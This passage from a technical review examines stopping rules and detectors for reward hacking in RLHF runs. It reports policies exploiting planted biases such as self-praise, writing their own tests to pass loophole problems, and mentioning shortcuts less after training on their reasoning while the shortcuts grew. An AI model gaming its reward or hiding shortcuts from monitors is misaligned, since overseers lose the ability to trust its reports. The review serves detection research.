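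Solution features associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Under a stopping rule based on how often shortcuts were mentioned, the run would have appeared to improve greatly while the behaviour got worse. An e-process would not have helped, because the count of mentions could be accurate and still miss the unmentioned shortcuts.

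Mentions of shortcuts probably fell because of training on the reasoning. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, they stayed roughly constant. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to seal some of the labels, so that the training team never sees them or uses them in the reward. This leaves the team fewer labels for its own decisions. In the hypothetical run, sealing a quarter of the 200 comparisons at each checkpoint would lower the team's power to detect the fall between checkpoints 10 and 20 from 65% to about 55%.

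Fresh prompts prevent the team from adapting to a particular holdout set, but they are expensive when people do the rating, because every new version of the recipe would need another 4,000 comparisons.

A preregistered rule is a dated record of the null hypothesis, bets, reference model, metrics and error rate, written before the run starts. It takes almost no effort to write, but it can't cover unforeseen failures. The best compromise is probably to let the team stop a run, but not approve a checkpoint, for reasons outside the record. An unplanned stop may waste a good run, but it doesn't raise the betting test's chance of a false rejection.

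Limiting queries reduces how much the team can learn about the test. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, restricts how often teams can resubmit and uses a private part of the test set for the final ranking. A laboratory could do the same with its release test and reveal only whether a checkpoint passed. The team would then have less information to work out why a checkpoint failed.

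Even a private set becomes less reliable if the team tests a new version on it after each failure. If the team is allowed up to ten attempts and stops at the first pass, testing each attempt at the 0.5% level keeps the total error rate at 5%. In the running example, a betting test at that level takes about 260 comparisons instead of 150. Changing the raters, or how they measure quality, protects better against errors the raters share.

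## How well do stopping rules work on runs that exploit their reward?

A proof can bound a rule's false stops, but only experiments show how well the rule works on runs that exploit their reward. Researchers have begun to test stopping rules and onset detectors on simulated curves and on real runs with a known flaw in the reward. Several results look excellent, but they depend heavily on which healthy runs the test included, and some tests included none.

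### Stopping after two falls

One simple rule ends a run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a scheduler, the software that shares processors among training jobs. When the rule stops a job, the scheduler keeps the job's best checkpoint and gives its processors to another job.

The rule was tested on simulated training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, the underlying score rose until the end. The simulation added random noise to every score and evaluated each run after every 15% of training. In the table, precision is the share of stops that were correct, and recall is the share of exploiting runs that the rule stopped.

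| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Always stop 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The last rule stops every RLHF run, so its precision is the share of those runs that exploit their reward. The loss rule has the same precision, so it does no better than stopping runs at random. This follows from the design of the simulation, in which the loss levels off at about the same time in healthy and exploiting runs.

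The false-positive rates look too low, because a rule that stops every RLHF run must stop 100% of the healthy ones, not 64.5%. The figures make sense only if the healthy jobs include other kinds of training in the same workload, which the rule does not stop. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, a rule that stops after two falls in a row would have a false-positive rate of about 2%. With the noisiest scores that Zhang and colleagues tried, recall fell to 69.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 14.0% of all healthy jobs, or about 22% of healthy RLHF runs.

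Even these rates are probably optimistic, because a healthy run in the simulation always improves. Real runs can level off. Suppose the true score is flat, and the six evaluations before the end of the run have independent, equally noisy errors. All 720 orderings of the six scores are then equally likely, and 349 of them contain no two consecutive falls. The rule therefore stops the run with probability

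1 − 349/720 ≈ 52%.

The rule depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the falls, so less noisy evaluations would not help. More frequent evaluations make the problem worse. With 20 evaluations of a flat curve, the probability of two consecutive falls is about 97%.

A developer loses little by stopping on a true plateau, but the rule also stops runs that are slowly improving. In the hypothetical run with 20 checkpoints, it would end training by checkpoint 10, before any decline, about half the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent evaluation can save more compute than it uses, since evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 9.9% at the usual interval. They do not report how many of the extra stops were false.

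Requiring three falls in a row reduces the probability of stopping a flat run with six evaluations to about 11%. But in the simulation, this rule stopped 57 jobs instead of 93, so it must have missed more than a third of the exploiting runs. CUSUM and e-detectors would make better use of the same scores because they account for the size of each fall.

### Runs with a planted bias

Detectors are hard to test on real runs because nobody knows when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model either to follow instructions or to answer medical questions. One language-model judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second checked for a single irrelevant feature, such as praise for the answer itself.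 The proxy reward was

rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

The rubric score alone served as the measure of true reward. Wang and colleagues tried four features on each of the two tasks, and the policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight combinations.

Onset was defined as the first step at which two measurements, each averaged over five neighbouring steps, both reached their thresholds. The measurements were the average gap between the proxy reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature. Combining gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with share thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% gave 12 pairs. The most common of the 12 resulting steps became the reference onset.

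| Planted feature | Task | Reference onset | Range over 12 threshold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closing | medical | 68 | 68–79 |
| Set closing phrase | medical | 91 | 91–95 |
| Particular words | instructions | 116 | 115–161 |
| Three-part format | instructions | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | medical | 460 | 460–466 |
| Self-praise | instructions | 478 | 478–492 |

For the three-part format, the onset moves by up to 142 steps depending on the thresholds used to define it. An alarm at step 383 would be 82 steps late by the reference definition but on time by a stricter one. Anyone who reports a detection delay should therefore also state how they defined onset.

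After onset in this sense, the rubric score fell in some runs and only levelled off in others. A developer who stops at onset may therefore be stopping a run whose true reward is not falling, although the policy is probably learning little of value by then.

### How closely a detection agent located the onset

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that looks for the onset in training logs. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward, but not the two judges' separate scores. In successful cases, the agent compared early and late answers and proposed a shortcut that the policy might be exploiting. It then measured how common the shortcut was at several training steps and searched more closely where it became more common.

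They compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read the model's written reasoning at 16 fixed steps. The table adds up each detector's errors over the six runs. The third column includes an error only if the predicted step fell outside the range given by the 12 threshold pairs.

| Detector | Total error from reference onset | Total error outside the range | Runs missed |
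|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 11 steps | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, three Claude models | 269–420 | 86–329 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 217, over three runs | 172, over three runs | 3 |

The best version of the agent was very accurate on five of the six runs, with an average error of less than eight steps. The other run, which had the three-part format, accounted for 82 of the agent's 120 total steps of error. The agent also did better than Claude Code with the same underlying model, so the search procedure seems to help.

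However, these errors don't measure how late the agent would detect the shortcut during a live run, because it worked with the complete log. It could learn what the shortcut looked like from late answers and then trace it back. During a live run, it would have to recognise the shortcut while it was still rare. In an earlier trial with a different model, the agent looked at little besides the first and last checkpoints and placed the onset at step 631, more than 500 steps late.

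The experiment also does not measure false alarms, because the policy exploited the reward in all six test runs. The two runs without exploitation could have served as controls, but two are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the agent had raised no alarm on either, a rate as high as 78% would have been consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

### A benchmark with the same weakness

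Some of the damaged policies showed no sign of damage on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers. After training on instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction following, down from 31.7 before training. A version trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 for the version without the bias.

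Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge scores responses higher for some of the same features that the policy learned to exploit. If so, a stopping rule based on Arena-Hard would not have stopped this run, no matter how many comparisons it used.

The choice of reference model mattered too. The policy that learned to add polite closings scored 43.2 on medical questions, compared with 47.4 for the version without the planted bias. But it still scored slightly higher than the starting model's 42.8, so a comparison with the starting model would have shown no harm.

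### Forecasting the onset before training

The time of onset varies even when the training recipe stays the same. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs of two small language models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In most runs, the loophole let the model earn full reward by writing its own tests for its code. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole.

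A model that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset tended to come earlier with more answers per prompt, and also when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that problem order matters because putting easy problems first groups the hard ones late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

Their simulator forecasts onset without training the full model. It starts with the probability that the untrained policy's answer to each prompt will be correct, exploit the loophole, or do neither. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then updates them. Behaviour that earned more than the average reward for its prompt becomes more likely on that prompt and on others. The simulator estimates the strength of these effects from a few real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range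 of possible onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast the median onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The forecasts had an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies between repeats. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model.

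One of the eight recipes lowers both average errors. Its error was zero for both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the evaluation assigned all of them the final step. Without it, the averages are about 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator was hardly better than five real runs at predicting the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. That step matters most to a developer who wants to catch exploitation as it begins.

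### Using a forecast in a stopping rule

A forecast could supply the prior that a Bayesian stopping rule needs. In the earlier example, a developer at checkpoint 17 began with even odds that the win rate had fallen by 0.05 since the peak, and labels showing a fall of that size raised the probability to 63%. If 80% of simulated runs had begun to decline by that checkpoint, the developer could start from 80% instead. The same labels would then raise the probability to about 87%, enough to stop even if a false stop were three times as bad as a late one. If only 20% of simulated runs had declined, the labels would raise the probability to 30%, and training should continue.

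This works only if the forecast is about the right event. A forecast of when half of the answers will exploit a loophole doesn't predict when the win rate will fall, though a developer could use past runs to estimate how the two are related.

The forecast could also help the developer schedule evaluations. If it gives only a 20% chance of onset by checkpoint 7, the developer could skip the first seven evaluations and share their 1,400 comparisons among the other 13 checkpoints, giving each about 308 instead of 200. This would shorten the detection delay by about a third for a sudden drop, but by only about 8% for the smooth decline in the hypothetical run. However, about one run in five would begin to exploit its reward before evaluations began.

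The forecast is made before the run, so using it to time the looks doesn't weaken a group sequential test's guarantee. The forecast could also set the sceptics' starting stakes in an e-detector, where a bad forecast would only delay the alarm.

### Changing an answer's format to test the judge

Another way to detect exploitation is to change an answer and see how the judge's score responds. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make two kinds of changes. Some alter the format and keep the content, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Others alter the content and keep the format. If F is the average drop in score from changing the format and C is the average drop from changing the content, the test computes

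G = F / (F + C),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A value above 0.6 suggests that the answer owes its score mainly to its format.

The full system combines this test with two others, one for a decline in the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and one for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 human-labelled pairs of answers. They report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, although other tables in the paper give 71.7% and 75.2% for the same system.

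Precision depends on how common exploitation is. In the test data, about 17% of cases involved exploitation, and the reported false-positive rate was about 6%. If exploitation occurred in only 5% of cases, precision would fall to about 40% at the same recall and false-positive rate, so most alarms early in a run would be false.

The format test also misses most exploits that don't depend on format. Used alone, it caught only 12–18% of answers that contained confident false statements, flattery or invented citations. Tracking the correlation with human ratings caught 67–71% of them, but requires human labels throughout the run.

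Akter and colleagues report that alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline, but they count a decline as noticeable only when the human win rate falls below 0.50. If a policy peaked at 0.62 at checkpoint 4 and fell below 0.50 at checkpoint 9, an alarm at checkpoint 6 would count as three checkpoints early, even though quality had been falling for two checkpoints. In the hypothetical run, the win rate never falls below 0.50, so any alarm would count as early.

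### No proven limit on false stops

None of these four methods limits the probability of a false stop in a new run. The rates for the two-fall rule come from simulated curves with only one kind of healthy run. The evaluation of the detection agent included no healthy runs, and an accurate forecast of a recipe's typical onset can still be wrong for the run in progress.

The stress tests do come with a theorem, but it concerns a different quantity. It states that if G exceeds a threshold τ, the judge's score exceeds true quality on average by at least

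τ/(1 − τ) × C,

minus an allowance for errors in the altered answers. This bounds the size of the judge's error, not how often the alarm is wrong. It can also be uninformative. In the paper's own example of format exploitation, C is −0.12, so the theorem guarantees only that the judge's error is above some negative number.

No published study seems to have stopped reinforcement learning against a learned reward using a rule that relies on gold labels and has a proven limit on false stops. The closest studies either certify frozen checkpoints of models that learn to search or use e-processes to decide when to switch between training two image networks.

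A developer could add the missing guarantee against false stops by having the detector trigger a test instead of ending the run. After each alarm, raters would compare the current policy with a saved checkpoint on fresh prompts, and training would stop only if a betting test found the current policy worse. If the run had at most four tests, each with a 1.25% error rate, the chance of stopping while the policy was no worse than the checkpoint would be at most 5%, even if the detector were useless. If the checkpoint won 60% of comparisons, each test would need about 220 comparisons on average. A poor detector could still cause late stops, because raters would compare the policies only after an alarm.

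### Would changing the training work better?

Even a perfect stopping rule can only return the best checkpoint the run produced. In the hypothetical run, it could recover the 0.10 of win rate lost after the peak but could not exceed the peak of 0.62. A better training method might raise that peak.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested one such method, SignCert-PO. Many algorithms have the policy write several answers to each prompt, then make the answers with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. If the reward model puts a bad answer on the wrong side of the average, training reinforces it. SignCert-PO therefore estimates how easily each answer could change sides. Let A be the answer's reward minus the group's average, and let δ be the distance between the answer's internal features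 in the reward model and the group's average features. The smallest change to the reward model's final layer that could reverse the sign of A has size

Δ = |A| / δ.

The method multiplies an answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. An answer keeps almost all of its influence when Δ is much larger than ε, but it pushes training in the opposite direction when Δ is below ε.

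In a summarisation experiment, the gold reward under ordinary training peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. Even stopping exactly at that peak would have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO had at the end of training. The next table compares the final policies by how often a gold model preferred their answers to human-written reference answers.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
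|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training worked badly, and little or not at all where that training worked well. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, so SignCert-PO still needed gold labels, which came from other language models, not people. With a very weak KL penalty, gold reward collapsed under both methods, so a run with SignCert-PO may still need a stopping rule.

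Another option is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a small, 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a larger reward model labelled the better answer in each pair, and a new proxy reward model learned from those labels. The policy then trained against the new proxy for 6,000 steps.

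Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round as the proxies came closer to the gold model. Training each proxy on the preferences from all rounds so far worked much better than using only those from the latest round. But for most versions of the method, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

The harm from a late stop depended on which model the next round started from. Restarting from the original model was reliable but discarded the previous round's policy training. Starting from a later policy, or from a mixture of earlier ones, often failed to undo early overoptimisation. Stopping in time therefore seems most valuable for developers who keep training the same policy from round to round.

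Retraining also uses labels that could otherwise go to testing, unless the developer retrains on comparisons already used in the test. The four rounds used about 4,000 preference labels, the number needed to evaluate all 20 checkpoints of the hypothetical run.
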